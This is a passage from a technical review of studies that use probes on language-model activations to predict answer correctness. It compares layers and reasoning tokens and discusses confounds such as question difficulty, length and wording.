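| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| MATH, levels 1–2 | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

An onset at 5% means layer 1 or 2. It's hard to see how a model could have looked up an obscure fact by then. In nine of the eleven recall combinations, the probe at the onset layer did not beat the text-only baseline, so the early signal may reflect little more than the question's wording. Later layers seem to add something, since the peak AUROC was above the baseline in all eleven. Part of that advantage comes from selecting the highest of 21 scores on about 100 questions.

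The hard MATH problems fit poorly with the hypothesis that onset shows how much work a problem takes. They should have had the latest onsets, but theirs were almost as early as those for recall. Ghosh and colleagues have no confirmed explanation. They advise treating one of the four onsets as noise because its probe was tested on only 12 questions, but the other three are all at 5%. Without GSM8K, the gap between mathematics and recall falls to 12.6 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 25.8.

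GSM8K gives the best support for a late signal. The question's wording barely predicted whether the answer was correct, the probe beat the text-only baseline in all four models, and AUROC did not reach 0.65 until at least 30% of the way through the layers. But the signal was weak. Its peak AUROC averaged 0.71, compared with more than 0.9 for PopQA. Across the six tasks, higher peaks generally went with earlier onsets, so the measured onsets may partly reflect how strong the signal is rather than where it starts.

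Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, also compared recall with reasoning, but their probes predicted which multiple-choice option was correct. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and applied the probes at the last token before the answer. In all three models, probe accuracy on SciQ (science questions) and BioMixQA (biomedical questions) rose through the middle and late layers.

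On logic and mathematics questions (LogiQA and MathQA), the probes for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the accuracy of always naming the most common option. They peaked at 0.29 to 0.34, against baselines of 0.28 for LogiQA and 0.24 for MathQA. The Qwen probe did better from about layer 20 of 28, reaching 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA. Wang and colleagues used different prompt templates for the two kinds of task, so they ran every benchmark with both. SciQ and BioMixQA still had higher peaks on average than LogiQA and MathQA.

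This result fits the probes' failure on GSM8K in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments. Before the model writes anything, a linear probe can often identify the answer to a recall question but usually not the answer to a reasoning question. A correctness probe may still predict success on reasoning problems from how difficult they look, without access to a solution.

Wang and colleagues also show why early layers are hard to compare between tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of near-zero activations in the first four layers varied across 24 benchmarks, but much of that variation came from how the questions ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the differences shrank, and the new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one.

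### Why the last layers may do worse

If later layers change the residual stream only slightly, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B, that would explain why probe accuracy levels off. It would not fully explain a decline, which requires something to make the signal harder for the probe to read.

*DRIFT* reports that correctness became harder to predict in the later layers of three models on WebQuestions, a set of about 5,800 factual questions. Its detectors were small neural networks, not linear probes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose with minor fluctuations to 0.877 at about layer 20 of 28, then gradually fell. The peak was near layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, although Gemma's curve fluctuated a good deal. The Qwen peak matches the paper's score for detectors that read both question and answer, so the detectors behind these curves probably read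 answer tokens too.

Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that middle layers gave better predictions than early or late ones. They used a 28-layer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained their predictors on 7,450 GSM8K problems and tested them on 1,294. For each problem, they generated 100 solutions, interrupted them after every 16 tokens up to 256, and forced the model to answer. The predictors were trained to estimate the share of correct answers at each length.

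Small neural networks using activations from before the model began its solution predicted these shares best at layer 16, with a correlation of 0.742. Correlations were below 0.6 in layers 1 to 6 and fell to similar levels in layers 21 to 28. For this model and task, early and late layers therefore predicted the shares about equally well, and both did worse than the middle layers.

Both papers attribute the decline in late layers to those layers' role in producing output. According to *DRIFT*, the last layers convert the activations into a form suited to choosing the next token and discard information about confidence that isn't needed for that choice. Brown and colleagues suggest that late layers become too specialised for generating output to keep general signals about reasoning. They add that early layers hold mainly surface features, which would explain why those layers also predict correctness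 less well.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. It predicts a peak before the last layer, and Skean and colleagues found the same pattern on many tasks unrelated to correctness. The refusal result in Qwen3-1.7B also fits. Whether the model will refuse, which affects what it writes next, was easiest to predict at the last layer, while correctness was easiest to predict in the middle. However, all three GPT-2 models also choose a next token, and their best layer for judging supplied answers was the last one.

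"Discard" is also stronger than the results justify, because a lower score shows only that the information is harder for the detector to use. The detectors in *DRIFT* and in the work of Brown and colleagues were nonlinear, so the decline is not just a limitation of linear probes.

Neither paper tested the explanation by changing the activations. One such test would remove the late-layer directions that most affect the next token and then retrain the probe. The probe's score should recover if those directions had been masking the correctness signal, but not if later layers had erased the signal or encoded it in a more complex form.

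*DRIFT* also predicts that the gap between intermediate representations and output grows with model size, which would make its detector more effective on larger models. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was stable on WebQuestions and improved with size on MMLU-Pro, a set of professional multiple-choice questions. But these results don't measure how much better the middle layers are than the last one, and that difference could stay the same while the scores for both improve.

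Some of the decline could also come from the measurement. The final normalisation may affect the last point of a curve, but it can't explain a fall that starts at layer 20 of 28. Poorly tuned detectors could contribute too, though Brown and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each layer.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which linear probes separated true statements from false ones, and concludes that a model determines truth in its early to middle layers. It argues that later layers may still produce a wrong answer because the model's training data was biased or the model learned to lie. This could explain some errors, but not why probes become less accurate after the middle layers. Probes on supplied statements also can't show that the model had worked out the right answer before giving a wrong one.

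### Cases where early layers come out ahead

A few results favour early layers, but none is strong evidence that early layers generally predict correctness better. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) has a section called "Early Layers Predict Success", but "success" there means the model's ability to reassemble words that the tokeniser has split into pieces. The probe also read a layer chosen in advance from the experiments on that process, so the result does not compare early layers with late ones.

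The clearest cases of early layers predicting better in ordinary language models come from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. When they chose the layer separately for GSM8K, the best one in Ministral 8B was layer 2 of 36, with an AUROC of 0.637 compared with 0.574 at layer 18. In the 64-layer DeepSeek model, the best was layer 12, with 0.642 compared with 0.554 at layer 44. Both best layers are in the first quarter of their model's depth.

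These leads of 0.06 and 0.09 are probably too large to come only from choosing the best of 16 or 18 measured layers. But the table compares each early layer only with the layer that did best on TriviaQA, so it doesn't show how far the early layers led the late band. The scores are also low, and in the other four models the best layer for GSM8K was at a depth of 0.41 to 0.75. The two early peaks are hard to reconcile with the late GSM8K onsets that Ghosh and colleagues found, although they used different labels and models.

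Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, found the most pronounced shift towards early layers in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, passing the whole text through all its layers each time. Every position can draw on every other, including later ones. They studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, over 128 steps. At seven of these steps, they trained linear probes at every layer to predict whether the finished output would be correct, averaging the activations within each quarter of the output.

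In LLaDA, the best layers were mostly between 22 and 28 of 33, except in programming, where they ranged more widely. Dream's best layers were between 15 and 25 of 29 for mathematics, programming and science questions. The exception was a task with 272 requests to write structured data in a given format:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream's best layer | 17 | 21 | 23 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

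By step 32, the model has already filled in part of the output. Layer 4's activations can reflect this text, so its score isn't an early prediction in the way a score at the last prompt token is. The probe may also be using the form of the text. On this task, probes could tell long outputs from short ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When Chiu and Liu matched correct and incorrect outputs by length, the best AUROC for correctness fell from 0.84 to 0.75, the largest drop among their eight combinations of model and task.

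The estimate is also less stable than the others. Choosing the layer and the part of the output on separate data lowered Dream's AUROC on this task by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.01 over the whole study.

Chiu and Liu suggest that the shift comes from Dream's training, which started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. The best layers for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics, programming and science questions were between 18 and 27 of 28. Dream may have kept this arrangement for harder tasks while learning to use lower layers for simple formatting. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, shows no such shift. But the two models also differ in their data, tokenisers and architecture, and Chiu and Liu say a controlled fine-tuning experiment, such as training the same base model in different ways, would be needed to confirm the explanation.

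## Layers and tokens in a written chain of reasoning

The measurements so far mostly come from a single token, usually the last one in the prompt. But many models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. "Early" can then refer to a layer near the start of the model's computation for one token, or to a token near the start of the text.

### How an early layer can come after a late one

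An early layer can use words that late layers produced at earlier tokens, both during a written chain of reasoning and at the end of an answer. For example, once a model working out 17 × 24 has written "17 × 20 = 340", even layer 1 can use the 340 at every later token.

Before a 32-layer model processes token 500 of its reasoning, it has made 500 complete passes through its layers, one for the last prompt token and one for each of the first 499 reasoning tokens. Layer 3 at token 500 can therefore come at the end of a chain of 500 × 32 + 3 = 16,003 successive layers, while the chain ending at layer 30 of the last prompt token is at most 30 layers long.

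Late layers can pass information back to early ones only through the written text, because attention reads earlier positions only at the same depth. Layer 3 at token 500 can't use anything a late layer computed at token 499 unless the model wrote it down. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single token carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, whereas the activations at one layer consist of thousands of numbers.

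### The layer-by-token grid

To separate the two meanings of "early", a study needs a grid of probe scores, with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. These AUROCs are invented:

| | Last prompt token | Token 50 | Token 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Layer 30 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

At the last prompt token, layer 30 leads layer 3 by 0.12. At token 500 it leads by only 0.02, and layer 3 predicts correctness better than layer 30 did before the model started writing.

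The researcher must choose which tokens to compare across traces (a trace is the reasoning text for one question). Fixed positions, such as token 50, are simple, but shorter traces drop out at later positions. Percentages keep every trace in the comparison, but the halfway point might be token 100 in one trace and token 1,000 in another, and it can't be located until the model has finished. Markers such as "Step 3" line up similar points in the reasoning if the model writes in that format.

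Splitting the data by question matters even more here, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* points out.

If the label can change within a trace, a step's position alone may predict it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that detects faulty steps in medical reasoning with an AUROC of about 0.82. In the original model's traces, the share of faulty steps rose from 8.9% in the first fifth of the reasoning to 46.0% in the last. Another probe could tell early steps from late ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, so part of the first probe's performance may come from detecting position. Comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only the position can test for this. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), where the label is the type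 of reasoning operation, probes on activations outperformed such a classifier for every operation in all three models.

### Predicting success before and during the reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's activations predict whether its reasoning will succeed, before it writes the first token. They used three sets of mathematics problems and two models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They compared probes that were small neural networks with BERT, a text classifier without access to the model's activations. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the headings of the last three columns give the share of the reasoning already written.

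| Model and problems | BERT, before writing | Probe, before writing | Probe, 10% | Probe, 50% | Probe, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
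| Mistral 7B, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

Before the model wrote anything, the probe was more accurate than BERT in all six cases, but some of the differences are small. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the probe also benefited from a choice among layers.

The written reasoning added surprisingly little outside AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Even there, most of Mistral's gain came in the last tenth of the text, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. BERT's accuracy also rose on those traces. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong solutions often suggest that the question is faulty, which a classifier can detect from the words.

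Before Llama began writing, the layers that best predicted whether its answer would be correct were mostly between 11 and 17. Afzal and colleagues then followed only the best layer for each dataset through the reasoning, so their results can't show whether the best layer changes as the text grows.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed only the last layer, at different points in the reasoning. Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider and reach another, so they cut each trace into chunks with one intermediate answer each. A second language model graded those answers, and the probe predicted each grade from the chunk's last token. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probes could have a hidden layer, but many of those selected were linear.

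The researchers also tested earlier points in each chunk. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Accuracy is a weak measure here because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, but AUROC also rose towards the answer, so the trend is probably real.

An early point in a chunk can come late in the trace. MATH traces had about six chunks each, so a probe at the start of the fifth chunk can draw on four previous answers. If the model has already found the right answer, its next answer will probably be right as well, so the probe may be detecting the earlier correct answer instead of predicting the result of new reasoning.

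### Long traces and hard questions

Models tend to write more on questions they find hard, which distorts comparisons between early and late tokens. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used 1,500 problems from MATH, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. The input to a linear probe was the final layer's activations at the last four tokens written so far. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC stayed around 0.8 until past token 100 and then declined.

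By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 traces were left, and these long traces came disproportionately from hard questions. This alone can lower the AUROC. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones, and a probe detects only whether a question is easy. By token 300, 90 of the easy traces have ended, while all 100 hard ones continue. The probe now gives most of the remaining traces the same score, so its AUROC falls.

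| | Easy: right / wrong | Hard: right / wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 4 | 80 / 20 | 30 / 70 | 0.75 |
| Token 300 | 8 / 2 | 30 / 70 | 0.59 |

At token 300, the probe still detects easy questions as well as it did earlier, but few easy questions remain. David explained the decline in a similar way and found that the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group.

Differences in problem difficulty also raise the AUROC at the start. After four tokens, it was 0.84 overall, but 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. With those success rates, a classifier that used only a problem's difficulty group would have an AUROC of 0.77.

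David also stopped all output at 512 tokens. If traces were marked wrong for reaching this limit without an answer, the probe could score well by predicting which problems need a long solution.

Trace length alone can strongly predict correctness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), it predicted correctness on 500 MATH problems with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. When *ReasonOps* (2026) compared different attempts at the same problem, the AUROC for length was only 0.55. The two studies used different data, but they suggest that length mostly reflects which problem the model is working on.

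Within one column of the grid, all layers are tested on the same traces, so this selection doesn't favour any layer, but it does affect comparisons between columns. If the late layers lead by 0.10 at token 4 and by 0.03 at token 512, the smaller lead at token 512 may come from the questions that remain. The researcher can check by repeating the comparison at token 4 with only the traces that reach token 512.

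### Why two studies disagree about the first steps

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, seem to contradict David, whose probe scored 0.84 after four tokens. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded its activations just before each step marker and the final-answer marker. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the answer would be correct. Averaged over layers, the AUROC was 0.83 for features from the end of the reasoning and 0.63 for features from the first steps.

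In this experiment, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Moving from the first steps to the last added 0.20. The late-step features peaked at 0.87 at layer 29, only 0.04 above their average across layers.

Differences in problem difficulty probably explain a good part of the disagreement. David deliberately combined very easy and very hard problems, whereas GSM8K covers a narrower range of school mathematics. Within David's difficulty groups, the gap between the two early scores shrinks from 0.21 to between 0.09 and 0.14. Other results on GSM8K agree with those of Sun and colleagues. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia questions were close to chance on GSM8K when applied before the model wrote anything.

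The type of feature seems to explain little of the gap. Sun and colleagues' AUROC of 0.63 comes from the change in activations between the first two step markers, and taking a difference could cancel information about the question that is present at both. But when they used the two sets of activations themselves, the AUROC was 0.61. The remaining gap may come from the models, David's token limit, or the average over layers, which includes weak early ones.

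The two studies also measure "late" differently. David takes late tokens at a fixed token count, when the model may still be far from an answer. Sun and colleagues take late features just before the final answer, after the model has written its last step. A probe there can detect signs of a finished calculation, such as an error in the last line. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of only 0.649, and balancing the data by length hardly changed the result, so length isn't the main reason for the high late score. However, the predictor trained on GSM8K did not transfer well, scoring 0.73 on MATH and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions written without the fixed format.

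Both results could be true if early tokens mainly reflect how hard the question is and late tokens also reflect how the attempt has gone so far. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) supports this explanation. Its correctness predictor ranked attempts at the same question much less accurately than attempts at different questions, and its AUROC fell and then rose during the reasoning.

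An ordinary AUROC can hide this weakness, as with the programs that Campos and colleagues tested. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) splits the pairs of correct and incorrect traces into those from the same question and those from different questions. One measure of the model's certainty ranked 58% of same-question pairs correctly and 80% of different-question pairs. On average, 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC was still 0.80. A study that samples several traces per question should therefore report a second grid for same-question pairs, which could have a different best layer.

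### When the answer itself becomes readable

Other studies probe for the answer instead of its correctness, which gives more direct evidence of when the model works it out. *Reasoning Theater* compares easier questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, with graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start of its reasoning, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the other model gradually became more accurate, at nearly the same rate.

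The paper shows the accuracy of the attention probes described earlier as a grid. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the answer became readable quite suddenly at about layer 20 and remained so up to layer 60. This kind of probe evidently could not recover the answer from the first third of the layers, even with access to the earlier text.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used small nonlinear probes on 12 tasks and found a similar contrast. One task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As the model counted, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5 until the last digit, when the probability jumped to 0.97 in a model trained on the task and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On knowledge questions, the probes found some signal in the first few tokens. But these early predictions were usually less accurate than the model's own answers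 without written reasoning, so the signal was probably a rough guess. The probes worked best on layers between the middle and the end of the network.

The most complete grid comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token, layer and variable, with 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. They defined the time at which the value of a variable v becomes readable as

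t*(v) = the first token t at which the best layer's accuracy exceeds 0.9

For problems of this form, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations during the prompt identified B in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. During the reasoning, accuracy for both rose above 97%. B became readable in the step that works it out, and A only in the last step. All nine models showed this order. Accuracy for a variable that wasn't needed for the answer stayed below 44%.

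Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations with those from a different problem, four layers and one equation at a time. Replacing activations in the written reasoning could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing them in the prompt had little effect. But they kept the rest of the written reasoning fixed, so the prompt could not influence the answer by changing what the model wrote.

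These results are compatible with those of Afzal and colleagues, whose probes had to predict whether the model would succeed, but not its solution. The arithmetic problems are artificial, with single-digit values and worked examples in the prompt. Because t* uses the best layer at each token, it shows when a value appears but not in which layer.

### What a single column misses

Comparing layers only at the last prompt token will miss these sub-answers, because the model hasn't computed them yet. Late layers may seem to predict correctness poorly at that token, even on a task where they perform most of the computation fifty tokens later.

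Comparing layers at a single token partway through the reasoning can also mislead. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses layer-by-token grids to study a model's decisions about using tools. Before the model wrote anything, probes predicted these decisions well. They did worse 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. Afzal and colleagues' probes dropped to near chance on AQuA at the 10% mark. One possible reason is that the last prompt token has the same role in every question, while the token at 10% could be a number in one trace and a comma in another. At such a point, a comparison might find little difference between layers because every layer scores badly.

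In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found opposite results for the two meanings of "early". They ran two models on GSM8K twice, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied a single reasoning token's activations from the first run into the same layer at the final prompt position of the second, and recorded how often the model reached the correct answer.

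| Source of the activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0% | 23.2% |

Without any copying, the models answered 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems correctly. The most useful activations came from middle or late layers but from early tokens. Activations from early tokens may have helped mainly by getting the model to start reasoning, so their usefulness doesn't mean that those tokens already held the answer. Copied activations from verbs and names often led the model to write out its reasoning after all, and those from early tokens worked best when it had room to do so.

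## What else a probe may be reading: difficulty, wording and confidence

A linear probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without detecting anything about the answer itself. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions, getting 450 right and 50 wrong, and 500 hard ones, getting 150 right and 350 wrong. Pairing each of the 600 right answers with each of the 400 wrong ones gives 240,000 pairs.

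The early-layer probe can detect only whether a question is easy or hard, so it gives all easy questions the same high score and all hard ones the same low score. The late-layer probe has some information about the individual answer, but it also tends to give easy questions higher scores. The table shows the share of pairs that each probe ranks correctly, counting ties as one half. The late-layer probe's shares are invented.

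| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Early probe | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 157,500 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| an easy question | an easy question | 22,500 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| a hard question | a hard question | 52,500 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| a hard question | an easy question | 7,500 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The overall AUROCs are

early: (157,500 + 0.5 × 75,000) / 240,000 = 0.81

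late: (0.8 × 157,500 + 0.7 × 75,000 + 0.2 × 7,500) / 240,000 = 0.75

So the early layer's probe scores higher overall, but among questions of equal difficulty it does no better than chance, while the late layer's probe scores 0.70. The overall score doesn't reflect this because about two thirds of the pairs compare a right answer to an easy question with a wrong answer to a hard one, and a probe can rank those pairs by difficulty alone.

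If researchers know which questions are hard, they can control for difficulty by calculating the AUROC separately for hard and easy questions. Usually they have no reliable difficulty score, so they rely on indirect controls.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | the probe only detects long questions | other signs of difficulty |
| Text-only baseline | wording that a simple classifier can use | wording that takes a better reader |
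| Regression on a known feature | the linear effect of that feature | nonlinear effects and features nobody measured |
| Cross-model baseline | anything another model can tell from the question | one model may simply read the question better |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | every difference between questions | differences in the text of the answers |

### Length and wording

Length is the simplest of these to check. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the probe predicted success on programming tasks far better than a linear baseline given only the prompt length. Three nonlinear models given only the length did no better than that baseline, so its linearity doesn't explain the gap.

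A text-only baseline also uses the question's words. It usually counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to rare ones, and fits a logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared its probes with four baselines. The first used the words, and the second used simple features such as length, capital letters and whether the question mentioned a year. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also included the question's category: well-known facts, obscure facts, or events after the model's training data ended. These categories served as a rough difficulty score, since Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions in them, respectively.

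The table gives the accuracy of each method at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right.

| Questions | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Words only | Best of the four baselines | Probe at its best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Well-known and obscure facts | 52.7% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Obscure facts only | 66.7% | 75.2% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

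On the full set, the probe scores 12 points above guessing but only 2.4 points above the best baseline. On obscure facts, it scores below the best baseline. Even the small gains overstate the probe's advantage, because its score is the best from 29 sets of activations.

How much the probe improves on the best baseline depends heavily on the model. On samples of PopQA questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA the margins were 21.3 and 9.6. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA. The paper's suggested explanation is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This is a guess, because the two model families differ in many other ways.

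A text-only baseline gives a single score, so subtracting it lowers every layer's score by the same amount and can't change which layer is best. The subtraction does show which layers predict correctness no better than the wording alone. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, this was true of most of the onset layers for recall questions. To test whether late layers add more information beyond the wording than early ones do, a researcher would have to give the probe the text features at every layer and compare the improvements over the text-only baseline.

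### Why mixed datasets flatter early layers

Combining datasets can recreate the problem of easy and hard questions on a large scale. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes at the last prompt token of Qwen3-0.6B to tell mathematics problems from trivia questions. In a first comparison of MATH and PopQA, length alone separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then selected 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length from four datasets. This cut the AUROC for length to 0.66, but a classifier that used the words still reached 0.991.

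A single direction in the activations distinguished trivia questions from mathematics questions with a score of about 0.99 at layer 1, rising to 1.00 by the middle layers. If a researcher pools the two types and the model is much better at trivia, a probe at layer 1 that merely recognises mathematics will also predict correctness well. Calculating the AUROC separately for each dataset avoids this.

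### Removing a feature by regression

Another approach is to take a known feature out of the activations before training the probe. The programming study did this for prompt length. For each of the 2,560 activations at a layer, it fitted a line to the training tasks,

hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼ × length

and subtracted the fitted value from hⱼ in both the training and the test tasks. In the training data, the remaining activations have no linear relationship with length, and neither does any weighted sum of them, so a linear probe can't score tasks simply by how long they are. The AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842.

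Length therefore explains little of the probe's success, but difficulty could still explain a lot of it. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and a hard task can have a short description. The study also included no early layers, so it can't show whether probes on early layers depend more on length than probes on late layers do.

Regression can also remove what the researcher wants to measure. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used it to remove the effects of source dataset, number of answer options and response length. Accuracy at identifying the type of reasoning fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. However, each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset also removed the label. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves all three classes with the same mean activations, and the best logistic probe for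 classes with equal means has weights of zero. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whether or not the activations contained a linear signal about reasoning itself, so the paper's conclusion rests on its other experiments.

Difficulty and correctness overlap only partly, but removing difficulty before training a probe still removes any part of the correctness signal that varies with difficulty. If the probe's score stays high, that is good evidence that it uses something more than difficulty, but a large drop is hard to interpret.

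*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies the regression to the probe's output instead. It removes the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and answer length from the probe's log odds, then calculates the AUROC. This takes one regression instead of thousands. However, the probe could still use these shortcuts during training and may have learned them in place of weaker signals.

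### Another model's activations

A classifier that counts words misses much of a question's meaning, so a cross-model baseline uses a second language model to capture more of it. The researcher gives this model the same questions and trains a probe on its activations to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. The second model has no access to the first one's computation, so its probe can succeed only by using the question.

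*From Behavior to Mechanism* used this control for a different label, whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer a prompt or ask for clarification. A probe on the activations of a model with only 1 billion parameters predicted this with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. The 70B model's own activations did barely better a quarter of the way through its layers, at 0.74. They did clearly better only towards the middle, reaching 0.83 or more from layer 36. These figures are imprecise because they come from just 100 prompts. The paper also acknowledges that some of the margin may come from the larger model representing the prompt in more detail.

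Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced this problem by comparing models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained logistic probes to predict its correctness from its own activations at the end of the question, and then from each of the other models' activations. They measured the gap

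gap = AUROC using the model's own activations − best AUROC using another model's

On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were slightly better than the others' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, by about 0.02. But they were also the best outside predictor of other models' success in seven of the nine factual comparisons, so they may simply represent questions better.

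### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was masking a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If two models each get half the questions right and agree on 80%, a probe that perfectly detects the second model's success will predict the first's with an AUROC of 0.80, even without any information specific to the first model.

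They therefore repeated the comparison on questions that only one of the two models got right. They restricted only the test set and kept the probes trained on all questions. Training on the disagreements would have created a new shortcut. The first model is right on those questions exactly when the second is wrong, so a probe could have learned to detect the second model's failure instead.

The table shows the gap averaged over layers. Ashuach and colleagues later added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They predicted whether its answers were correct, and also used its activations to do the same for the other models.

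| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

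With only the three smaller models, the gap was positive and statistically significant in all nine factual comparisons. Probes built from small neural networks gave similar results to linear probes. Neither kind of probe showed an advantage for mathematics.

The gaps on factual questions are small, and the scores are low. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a share of the distance from the other model's score to a perfect 1, so both scores can be estimated. On the TriviaQA disagreements, Llama's own activations gave an average AUROC of about 0.50, and the best outside activations gave about 0.49. At Gemma's best layers, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.48.

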